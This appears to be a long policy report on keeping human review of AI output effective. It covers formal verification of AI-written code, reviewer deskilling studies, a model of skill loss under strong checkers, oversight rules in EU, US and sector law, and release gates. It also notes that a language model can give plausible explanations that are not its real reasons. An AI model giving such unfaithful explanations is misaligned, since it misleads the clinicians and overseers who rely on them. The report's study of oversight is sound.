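Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FORGE, a system for producing evidence that could help certify AI-written software. An AI writes a program in a restricted form of the programming language Java. FORGE converts the program into mathematical models and runs three verification tools on them. One checks each action against its stated conditions, another looks for situations where the program gets stuck, and the third proves that certain properties always hold. FORGE returns any failures to the AI as instructions for the next draft.

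Wei and colleagues tried FORGE on controllers for a ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that detects chemicals. All 15 runs produced a program that passed all three tools within two or three drafts. When the AI received feedback only on compiling the code and extracting the models, all 15 runs ended with a program that failed at least one tool.

None of 30 single drafts passed, but they were not necessarily all dangerous. Eleven did not compile, and in ten others a name in the code clashed with a reserved word. In one run, a tool flagged an empty final state that was harmless in the Java program. FORGE's early templates also produced conditions that were always true, which code could pass without being meaningfully checked. An automatic audit now rejects such conditions.

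The controllers had only about 220 to 620 lines of code, so FORGE's results may not carry over to larger systems. FORGE also derives many of its formal conditions from the AI's program, which is a more serious limit for safety. If the program implements a requirement incorrectly, the conditions could contain the same error, as happened with the faulty programs that Wang, Chen and colleagues studied. FORGE checks that some part of the code is labelled as implementing each requirement, but a half-second delay labelled "prevents key bounce" could pass that check.

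Wei and colleagues describe their results as evidence towards certification. A manufacturer would still need validated requirements, qualified tools, independent checks, version control, evidence of how it developed the software and a review of the whole safety argument.

### Hazards outside the proof

A proof about an infusion pump's software covers only what happens between the electrical signal from the keypad and the command to the motor. Before the signal arrives, a doctor may prescribe the wrong dose, a nurse may hang the wrong bag, or a worn key may stop making contact. After the command, the motor may slip, the tube may kink, or the needle may come out of the vein.

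Engineers can include some of these hazards in a proof as assumptions. For example, they could prove that the pump delivers the right volume if each turn of the motor moves 0.1 millilitres. Someone then has to measure the volume per turn on new and worn pumps, at different temperatures and with thick and thin fluids. If a worn pump moves only 0.08 millilitres per turn, the patient receives 20% too little, even though the proof is still valid.

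Proof also reveals little about how people will respond to the pump. A tool can prove that an alarm sounds whenever the flow stops, but it can't prove that a nurse will hear it, understand it and reach the patient in time.

If nurses and engineers have tested the specification, a proof that the keypad code meets it could reasonably replace most line-by-line reading of the code. The manufacturer would still need to bench-test the finished pump by measuring what comes out of the tube, then watch nurses use it on a busy ward.

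## How do reviewers keep the ability to review?

If AI checkers, tests and proofs replace most of the reading, the pump manufacturer's engineers will get less practice at finding faults themselves. The manufacturer may still count on the engineers to take over when a checker breaks down or cannot handle a piece of code.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants that ran automatically while an operator watched. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. Knowledge also fades without use. People learn how a plant behaves by adjusting it and seeing the result. The operator also has to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

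The loss of reviewing skill can take a generation to appear. Bainbridge noted that the people monitoring automated plants at the time had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. The pump manufacturer's senior engineers likewise learned to find faults by writing and repairing code before AI agents existed. A new engineer who has only approved agents' changes may never develop that skill. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

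### Detection without AI in colonoscopy

The most direct evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas and other growths in the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to mark suspicious growths but still did some examinations without it. Sánchez reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations in the three months before they had the AI, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

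The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may instead have searched less carefully because they were used to the AI's marks.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

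| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the removal differed significantly from its starting rate, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall to about 23%, a rise to about 31%, or anything in between. The inexperienced doctors also gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss.

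Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work. Even a temporary effect matters for vetting, since an engineer whose checker suddenly fails is in the same position as those doctors. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a third study, also without random assignment, in which 53 doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years. Together, the three studies make a lasting loss seem less likely than the Polish result alone did, but a short-term drop is still plausible.

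### Pilots and programmers

Airlines have relied on automation for much longer. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots who flew a precision approach by hand. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total experience or the time since flight school. The study does not prove that practice improved performance, since pilots who fly more may differ in other ways. In other research, pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. This is discouraging for reviewers because their work depends almost entirely on thinking skills.

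Programmers who use AI may fail to learn a skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library they had never used. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant for help, but this group was not significantly faster. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, probably because the unassisted programmers had run into more errors and fixed them alone.

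Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write all the code averaged 39%, those who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 24%, and those who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. Each group had only four to seven people. They also chose their own approach, so the keener learners may have been the ones who asked about concepts. The experiment measured learning in one short session and does not show whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

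Reviewing an agent's work may be a poor substitute for writing code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the agent produced more accurate games but scored much lower on questions about their own code, even though they could inspect each edit and read the agent's summaries. When they had to extend the game without the agent, they did little better than the others, despite starting from better code.

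Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help lowered later unaided performance, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. But in a supervised experiment with 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores, and most of the gain remained a week later.

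AI also reduces some kinds of practice more than others. In the developer survey in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), respondents said that when they program with AI, they step through code with a debugger (a tool that runs a program one line at a time) less often. They also reported reviewing fewer pull requests but finding and fixing bugs about as often as before. These are impressions, and fixing a bug with an agent's help may teach less than fixing it alone.

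### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research built a mathematical model of how reviewers' skill can decline even in a well-run organisation. They chose the model's numbers for illustration, so the results below are simulations, not measured failure rates.

In the model, evidence about whether a proposal is faulty comes from three sources: basic checks that need no special training, the reviewers' skill, and an automated checker. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5% of sound proposals:

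detection rate = Φ(√(basic evidence + human skill + checker's evidence) − 1.645)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, and 1.645 is the threshold that keeps false alarms at 5%. Basic evidence is worth 0.25. A weak checker adds 2.25 and a strong one adds 16. If training raises the reviewers' skill from 2 to 3, the formula gives:

| Checker | Detection with skill of 2 | Detection with skill of 3 | Gain, in points |
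|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 68.3% | 75.8% | 7.5 |
| Strong | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 |
| Not working | 44.2% | 56.3% | 12.0 |

With a strong checker, the extra training prevents almost no errors on an ordinary day. It would help a great deal when the checker fails, but the checker in the simulation works 80% of the time. An organisation that minimises the combined cost of training and errors will therefore train its reviewers less when it has a strong checker. This result does not depend on carelessness, because Gan and Gan assume that the organisation foresees the loss of skill and pays for all the harm its errors cause.

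After a long period without a failure, the simulated organisations end up as follows:

| Checker | Human skill | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the strong checker, the evidence totals 0.25 + 0.48 + 16 = 16.73, which gives a detection rate of 99.3%. When the checker fails, the evidence drops to 0.73 and the detection rate to 21.5%. The organisation starts retraining immediately, so most of the gap closes within ten periods.

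The strong checker is still better on average. Over a long simulated history, the organisation that has it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker. These averages assume errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. But a redesign of the pump's software could both introduce new faults and produce code the checker cannot analyse, so errors would be most common when detection is lowest.

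In the model, the reviewers' evidence is also independent of the checker's, so the model overstates how many errors they catch together if they tend to miss the same ones. Some tools may make expertise more valuable, for instance by producing warnings that only an expert can interpret, which would give an organisation a reason to train more. Gan and Gan acknowledge both possibilities and note that no existing study isolates the effect they describe.

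### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organisation could plan to retrain its reviewers once a checker fails, but training takes time to have an effect. Gan and Gan give an example in which reviewers need a skill level of 1, lose 10% of their skill each period, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after the failure begins. The reserve has to cover the period in which the checker fails and the next three. Skill shrinks three times over that interval, so:

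starting skill × 0.9³ ≥ 1

starting skill ≥ 1 ÷ 0.729 ≈ 1.372

| Periods since the failure began | Skill if it starts at 1 | Skill if it starts at 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

The exponent is three because new training counts from period 4. Training already under way reduces the reserve needed. If a course that began earlier adds 0.2 in period 1, a starting skill of about 1.15 is enough.

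These units convert to detection rates. Suppose the pump manufacturer wants its reviewers to catch at least 80% of faults throughout the four periods without a checker. With the same 10% loss and the model's other values, they would have to catch about 89% when the failure begins. If they caught exactly 80% at that point, they would fall below the manufacturer's standard in the next period.

### Minimum practice for reactor operators and pilots

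Some regulators already require recent practice. Under the US federal regulation *Conditions of licenses* (eCFR), a power reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift work under another operator's direction, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to duty.

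To fly a type of aircraft, an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type within the previous 90 days. eCFR's *Pilot qualification* allows pilots to do these in an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the minimum must make three more takeoffs and landings under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine. The supervising pilot must also certify that the pilot is proficient.

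Both minimums count activity, which is easier to record than skill. A reactor operator can work seven quiet shifts without diagnosing a fault, and the pilot rule does not specify how much of each landing the pilot must fly by hand. Reactor operators also take an annual operating test, which addresses this weakness. According to Gan and Gan, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly manually more often, but government auditors found three years later that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

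### A practice rule for people who review AI proposals

Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules to reviewers. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of unaided checking and take a regular unaided test, and anyone who fell below the minimum would work under supervision. The minimum would be based on the detection rate the organisation needs, not on hours.

For the test, the pump manufacturer could plant known faults in some code changes and mix them with changes it has already verified. Reviewers would examine all the changes without the AI checker, and the manufacturer would record both detections and false alarms. Repeating the test with the checker available would show how much the checker adds, or whether automation bias makes reviewers miss faults they should catch. The planted faults should vary from test to test. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault,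 so training has to teach general ways of investigating as well as responses to familiar failures.

A useful test takes a lot of time. If it contains 100 faulty and 100 sound changes and each takes 48 minutes to review, it needs 160 hours, or 16 hours from each of ten reviewers. Someone also has to prepare the changes. A measured detection rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about eight points, so the test would reveal a drop to 50% but could easily miss a drop to 75%. It would also be a poor measure of any one reviewer's detection rate, because each reviewer would see only ten of the faults.

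Unaided practice can take less extra time if it is part of ordinary work. A reviewer could examine a real change and write down any faults before seeing the checker's report. The change would still get both checks, and comparing the two lists would give the reviewer the feedback that Bainbridge considered essential. If an unaided review took 48 minutes and one with the checker's help took 20, ten unaided reviews a month would add four hours and 40 minutes to each reviewer's work.

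In Gan and Gan's simulation, guaranteeing at least 50% detection during any checker failure adds about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the strong checker. The other two organisations already keep enough skill, so their costs don't change. An organisation can also accept more false alarms during a failure. If the one with the strong checker accepts them on 20% of sound proposals instead of 5%, its detection rate when the checker first fails rises from 21.5% to 50.6% without extra training, but reviewers have to investigate or postpone many more sound proposals.

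A reserve of skill may not be worth maintaining if the organisation can safely wait. If the pump manufacturer's checker is out of service for two days and no repair is urgent, the manufacturer can hold every change until the checker is working again. A second checker that works differently could also provide cover. There is also little point in having reviewers practise finding a kind of fault that even well-practised reviewers almost never catch.

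Waiting works only if somebody knows that the checker has failed. After an update to its AI model, a checker might start missing timing faults, such as violations of the half-second rule, while still producing reports that look normal. The manufacturer could detect this by regularly running the checker alone on newly planted faults.

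## What do current laws and regulators require?

Regulators set a minimum amount of recent practice for reactor operators and pilots, but the main rules on human oversight of AI contain nothing similar. Most of these rules require an organisation to involve a person, and many require that person to be competent, but very few require evidence that the person catches errors.

Most of these rules cover AI that runs inside a product or helps decide how to treat people, not AI that drafts work for engineers. If the pump manufacturer's agent changes the keypad software, ordinary medical-device law applies, as it would if an engineer had written the change. Since February 2026, US device makers have had to follow the international quality standard ISO 13485, which requires them to review, verify, validate where appropriate, and approve a design change before implementing it. The standard does not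 specify what share of faults these checks must catch.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024 and puts most of its requirements on *high-risk* systems. Some are stand-alone systems for uses that the Act lists in an annex, such as ranking job applicants. Others are part of products, such as medical devices, that an outside body must assess before sale. The neural network that learns how nurses type would probably be high-risk, because it would run inside the pump and its failure could harm a patient. The coding agent probably would not be, because it never becomes part of the pump.

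The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and narrowed the second group. An AI system now counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it only adds convenience. The manufacturer probably could not escape the rules by describing the typing network as a convenience, because a system whose failure would endanger health or safety still counts, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

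Article 14 applies to the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The legal text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to enable those people, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
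- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

A regulator could use the word "effectively" in Article 14 to challenge a system whose overseers miss most of its errors. But the article does not set a detection rate or require anyone to test the overseers. Being aware of automation bias is also weak protection, since the physicians in Pakistan still followed bad advice after their training on AI.

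The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. A nurse does not have enough authority if they suspect that the typing network has misread a dose but need a manager's permission to stop the pump. The deployer must also monitor the system, and must suspend its use and alert the authorities if there is reason to think the system presents a risk.

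The main evidence that Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires is the system's automatic logs, which the deployer must keep for at least six months. A log could show that the AI system changed a value from 10 to 100 and that a nurse pressed "accept", but not whether the nurse looked at the number. Some companies have even less evidence. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough, though the chart shows only who has the job, not whether they have the skill or time to do it.

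The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance from biometric data, such as facial recognition cameras. A deployer may act on a match only after at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Under Article 12, the system's logs must identify these people. However, EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. This could remove the second check where a false match might lead to an arrest. Even when two people check a match, a blurred image could easily mislead them both.

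### When the EU requirements start

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act do not apply yet. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing AI systems were late.

| High-risk system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone system for a listed use | From 2 December 2027 |
| System embedded in a product such as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
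| System already on the market before the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly after that date |
| System intended for public authorities, even if older | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Under the third row, old systems could stay outside the rules for years. If a hospital buys pumps with the typing network in July 2028 and their design never changes significantly, the articles may never apply to those pumps, unless the manufacturer intended them for public authorities. Medical-device law would still apply.

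For industrial machinery, the European Commission must write the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, into the EU's machinery rules by 2 August 2028. The amendment does not list Article 26 among the articles those rules must reflect. The maker of an AI-controlled factory robot will therefore have to make oversight possible, but the AI Act itself will not require the factory to assign a competent person to do it.

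The amendment also weakened a duty on all providers and deployers, not just those with high-risk systems. They must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI, whereas before they had to ensure that staff knew enough about it. Deployers of high-risk systems will still have to use competent overseers once Article 26 applies.

### Medical advice that a clinician can check

US law makes a clinician's ability to check software part of the test for whether the software is a medical device at all. Congress created the test in 2016 for *clinical decision support*, which is software that helps clinicians make decisions about patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists four conditions. To escape device regulation, the software must:

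1. not process medical images, or signals such as the trace of a heartbeat
2. display, analyse or print medical information, such as symptoms or treatment guidelines
3. support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition
4. enable that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software

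The four conditions are law, but the FDA's advice on how to meet them is not binding. For the fourth, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how they built it and how well it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected data for each patient. A doctor who sees that the software's recommendation assumes normal kidney function, for example, can check the patient's latest blood test.

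Software based on a language model can qualify. An official explained at a public briefing in March 2026 that it may meet the fourth condition if it gives the clinician enough to review, as recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). But it may be hard to provide an accurate account of how the software reached its answer, because a language model can give a plausible explanation that isn't the real reason for its output.

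### Why urgent uses fail the test

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth condition, because doctors may not have time to check its recommendations before acting. A doctor who needs five minutes to read the guideline behind a recommendation and compare it with the patient's records can easily do so when planning next month's treatment. But if the software warns that a patient may be having a stroke, those five minutes delay treatment, so the doctor will probably act on the warning first.

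The FDA's examples include pairs of programs that do similar work with different urgency:

| Software that can avoid device requirements | Software that must meet them |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event | Predicts the risk of such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a type of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
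| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

The programs on the left may give a single recommendation, which the FDA counts as failing the third condition. Since January 2026, the agency has said it does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

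Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not defined "time-critical". FDA officials said in March that some software predicting harm within 24 hours could still qualify as non-device software, and that use in acute care does not automatically make software a device. Developers must judge whether clinicians will have time to review the advice, and can ask the agency if unsure.

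The FDA also argues that urgency increases automation bias because people have less time to consider other information. This is plausible, but the guidance cites only one 2004 conference paper for it, and the experiments on doctors described earlier did not vary the time available. The simpler argument that people cannot review a document without time to read it does not depend on this evidence.

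Software that fails the test can still be sold if its developer meets the requirements for medical devices, which for many products include FDA review before sale. This is sensible because the regulator examines the software more closely when the clinician cannot.

Passing the test does not show how many errors clinicians catch, because the fourth condition concerns what the developer intends the clinician to be able to do. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests, but does not specifically recommend which tests would be enough. The experiments on doctors showed that having time to review advice does not ensure that a clinician will correct it.

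### Medicine factories

The EU's draft Annex 22, on AI in medicine manufacturing, comes closer to requiring evidence about the reviewer. It would cover AI that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* explains that the draft lets a manufacturer test a model less thoroughly if a human operator makes the decision. The manufacturer must then define the operator's responsibility and monitor the operator's training and "consistent performance", as it would for any other manual process. It must also keep records, and the operator may have to review every output.

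Replacing tests with operator review is risky if the operator catches few errors. Monitoring would help only if the manufacturer measured how many faulty outputs the operator rejects. Measuring consistency would not be enough, because an operator who approves every output is perfectly consistent.

Another clause would require a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. A manufacturer would therefore need to measure how well its staff do the job before it introduces the AI, and many organisations probably don't have this data.

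The *Pharmaceutical Online* article, by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes a case in which approving outputs one at a time was not enough. A drug company used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of *deviations*, which are departures from its manufacturing procedures. Quality staff approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. When reviewers compared several months of ratings, they noticed that one packaging site never received a rating above medium, although some of its deviations should have been rated high risk. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, so it relied on words such as "sterile", which packaging staff rarely used.

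Even competent, attentive staff could have approved those ratings, because the pattern was visible only across many outputs. A rule requiring a person to approve each output would not have exposed the pattern, but periodic comparison did. Although this is one consultant's account of one client, the pump manufacturer could face the same problem if its AI checker rated every keypad change as low risk.

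Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, so it is not yet in force and its wording may change. The consultation ended in October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, and the European Medicines Agency expected a final document by the end of 2026, according to the agency's *Summary notes* (2026).

The biggest open question is whether to allow generative AI, the kind that writes text or code. The draft excludes it from critical uses and, for other uses, requires qualified people to check that its outputs are suitable. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many respondents wanted the rules to depend on the risk of each use instead of ruling out a technology. EMA held a workshop on the subject in the summer of 2026, and its *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop* confirms that the agency was reconsidering the exclusion.

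### Aviation

Aircraft software must meet the usual aviation standards whether a person or an AI wrote it. Rules for AI systems that operate as part of the aircraft are less developed, because engineers cannot trace a trained network's behaviour to individual lines of code.

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not apply directly to certified aircraft. Instead, the 2026 amendment requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, into account when it writes detailed aviation rules for AI safety components. As with machinery, the amendment does not mention Article 26, so aviation rules would have to specify separately who must oversee the AI and what training they need.

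In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency put detailed guidance on trustworthy AI out for consultation. The guidance covers AI that assists people or works with them in a team, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It would require applicants to consider whether pilots and other users can understand and supervise the AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024, but it doesn't set requirements.

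### Engineers who seal their work

In the United States, a licensed professional engineer *seals* documents such as the drawings for a bridge, usually with a stamp and a signature. State laws generally let engineers seal only work that they did themselves or that others did under their *responsible charge*, which means direct control and personal supervision. These laws already apply to engineers who use AI.

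Florida's rule for engineers in responsible charge of a project sets an unusually clear test of understanding. The engineer must be able to answer questions from equally qualified engineers about the project's decisions, such as the design criteria, methods of analysis and choice of materials. The answers must show that the engineer made those decisions and knew enough to make them. An engineer who had only skimmed an AI's bridge design would probably fail this test.

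It is less clear whether an engineer can take responsible charge by checking a finished AI design. If the AI chose the size of every beam and the engineer agreed afterwards, other engineers could reasonably disagree about who made the decisions. The engineer would have a stronger claim to responsible charge after setting the design criteria, recalculating the critical loads and rejecting unsound choices. That takes much of the time the AI was supposed to save, although the engineer would still save time on the drawings.

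Sealing rules would probably not cover the infusion pump, because most states exempt engineers who design products for the manufacturer that employs them. The head of software safety may therefore not need a licence. The sign-off is the company's own safeguard, backed by medical-device law.

### Refusals of medical care

In several US states, a health insurer can refuse to pay for care only if a clinician makes the decision. California's law, in force since January 2025, prohibits an AI tool from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision after considering the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers must also review the tool's performance periodically and let the state inspect the tool.

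Arizona has had a similar requirement since July 2026. An insurer's medical director must personally review a refusal based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

These laws leave insurers free to approve care automatically. This makes sense for patients, because a wrong approval mainly costs money, while a wrong refusal can leave someone without treatment. Limiting the requirement to refusals also gives physicians fewer cases to read. But a physician who sees that the AI recommends refusal is exposed to the same automation bias as the radiologists who saw wrong suggestions. Neither state requires insurers to measure how often their physicians correct such a recommendation.

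### Which rules require proof?

| Rule | Requires a person | Requires competence | Requires proof that the person catches errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, and two people for some biometric matches | Yes | No |
| FDA test for decision support | Yes, a health professional | Assumes professional training | No, though the FDA may ask about usability tests |
| EU draft Annex 22 | Yes, where a person makes up for less testing | Yes | Partly, by monitoring consistency |
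| US engineers' seals | Yes, a licensed engineer | Yes | No, but Florida's engineers must be able to explain their decisions |
| California's law on refusals of care | Yes, a licensed professional | Yes | No |

Reviewers' competence is easier to regulate than their ability to catch errors, because an inspector can check a licence or training certificate. But the doctors who followed bad advice in the experiments were also qualified. Measuring how many errors a reviewer misses requires a test with known errors or a later comparison with what happened.

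Article 15 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but the Act doesn't require anyone to state how often the people overseeing the system catch its errors. A hospital could therefore know that the typing network misreads one entry in 10,000 without knowing whether nurses notice nine out of ten of those misreadings or one out of ten. The rate of unnoticed errors would be one in 100,000 entries in the first case and nine in 100,000 in the second.

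Some sector rules also leave out the newest AI. In 2011, US bank regulators asked banks to have their models challenged by people who were independent, well informed and influential enough to force changes. The regulators' 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank still has to manage the risks of an AI agent that drafts its credit decisions, but this guidance gives it no standard of review.

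### Can an oversight rule do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that oversight rules can make matters worse. Green compared 41 policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong and overriding it only then.

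Green's second objection is that the rules legitimise tools that an agency should not use. An agency can answer criticism of a flawed algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The public then feels safer than it is, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the employee who approved the output instead of the officials who bought the tool or the company that sold it.

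Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of human oversight. The public or its representatives could then review the agency's case and reject it. For the typing network, this would mean measuring how often nurses notice a misread dose before any hospital relied on them to do so.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar criticism of Article 14 but goes too far in claiming there is no evidence that human oversight works. The Swedish screening trial showed that people and AI can work well together. However, the trial supports only one carefully designed arrangement, and the AI Act does not require deployers to show that theirs works as well.

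There is still a good case for keeping the rules. Even a weak check stops some errors, as long as the reviewer cannot release changes that other checks have rejected. A rule that gives the reviewer authority also makes it harder for a manager to insist on a release. And a patient whose insurer refuses to cover treatment can question a physician, who must be able to give a medical reason.

Whether a rule helps or harms depends partly on what the organisation would do without it. The pump manufacturer would use coding agents anyway, so requiring human review can only add a check, as long as the manufacturer does not cut its testing in return. A police force, however, might get approval for an unreliable AI tool only by promising that an officer will check every output. If officers can't find the errors, the promise allows the force to use an unreliable tool that it otherwise could not have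 used.

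## How can a review requirement be enforced?

A rule can require a person to approve every proposal, but the record of approval doesn't show whether that person properly reviewed it. At the pump manufacturer, an engineer who spent an hour with a keypad leaves the same entry as one who clicked "approve" between meetings.

Naito cites an analysis of papers that two computer-science conferences accepted in 2025. About one in twenty passed peer review despite containing at least two references that AI had probably invented. Reviewers could have found these by searching for their titles. Naito also cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for a 2026 machine-learning conference, so even a detailed written review doesn't prove that a person read the paper.

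### Technical gates

A *technical gate* stops anyone from using a proposal until an authorised person has approved it. The pump could be built to run only software with a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A release server would hold the key and sign a version only after approval by two people who had not instructed the agent. If anyone altered the software afterwards, the signature would no longer match and the pump would not run it.

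A release gate catches missing approvals, approvals by the wrong person and late changes, but not careless approval. Engineers may also get around it by sharing passwords, using an emergency route after the emergency has ended, or changing a dose limit in a settings file that the gate doesn't cover. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that a system refuse an important action by default if it is unclear who authorised the instruction. They also recommend recording the rule that permitted each action, which would let an auditor look for releases that used the emergency route.

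Requiring a second approver is the main ongoing burden. If each review takes 48 minutes, two take 96 minutes of staff time, and an urgent repair has to wait until both approvers are available.

### The disputed rule at Amazon

In March 2026, journalists reported that Amazon had started requiring approval for AI-assisted work, which the company denies. Its retail website had just had several outages. Amazon lost 120,000 orders in an outage on 2 March and 6.3 million in another on 5 March, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

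The Financial Times reported an email to staff from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for Amazon's site infrastructure. The email reportedly said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, *‘Proceed with caution’*, 2026). The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes the requirement as already in force. The Financial Times also saw two versions of a document for a staff meeting, and only the first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents (Roytburg, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, 2026).

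Amazon said publicly that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools were false. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki.

Both accounts could be accurate if Treadwell proposed the rule and Amazon never adopted it. Other internal documents reportedly describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, such as ordering and payments. Engineers who change these systems must get extra approvals, document the change and pass automated checks. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that each change needs two reviews. These requirements apply whether or not engineers use AI, so they are consistent with Amazon's denial.

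A senior engineer's signature might not have prevented the wiki incident. The change itself may have looked reasonable, so the reviewer would have had to ask where the advice came from. Amazon says its systems allowed one team's mistake to have a "broader impact than it should have". Staged releases would limit the impact of such a mistake even if every reviewer missed it.

### Planting errors among real work

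To find out whether reviewers read what they approve, a company can plant known faults among the real changes. A scheduled test measures what reviewers can do when they know about it, whereas unannounced faults measure what they do on an ordinary day. Suppose the pump manufacturer gives each reviewer five planted faults a year:

| Share of such faults the reviewer normally catches | Chance of missing all five |
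|---|---|
| 80% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 30% | 17% |
| None | 100% |

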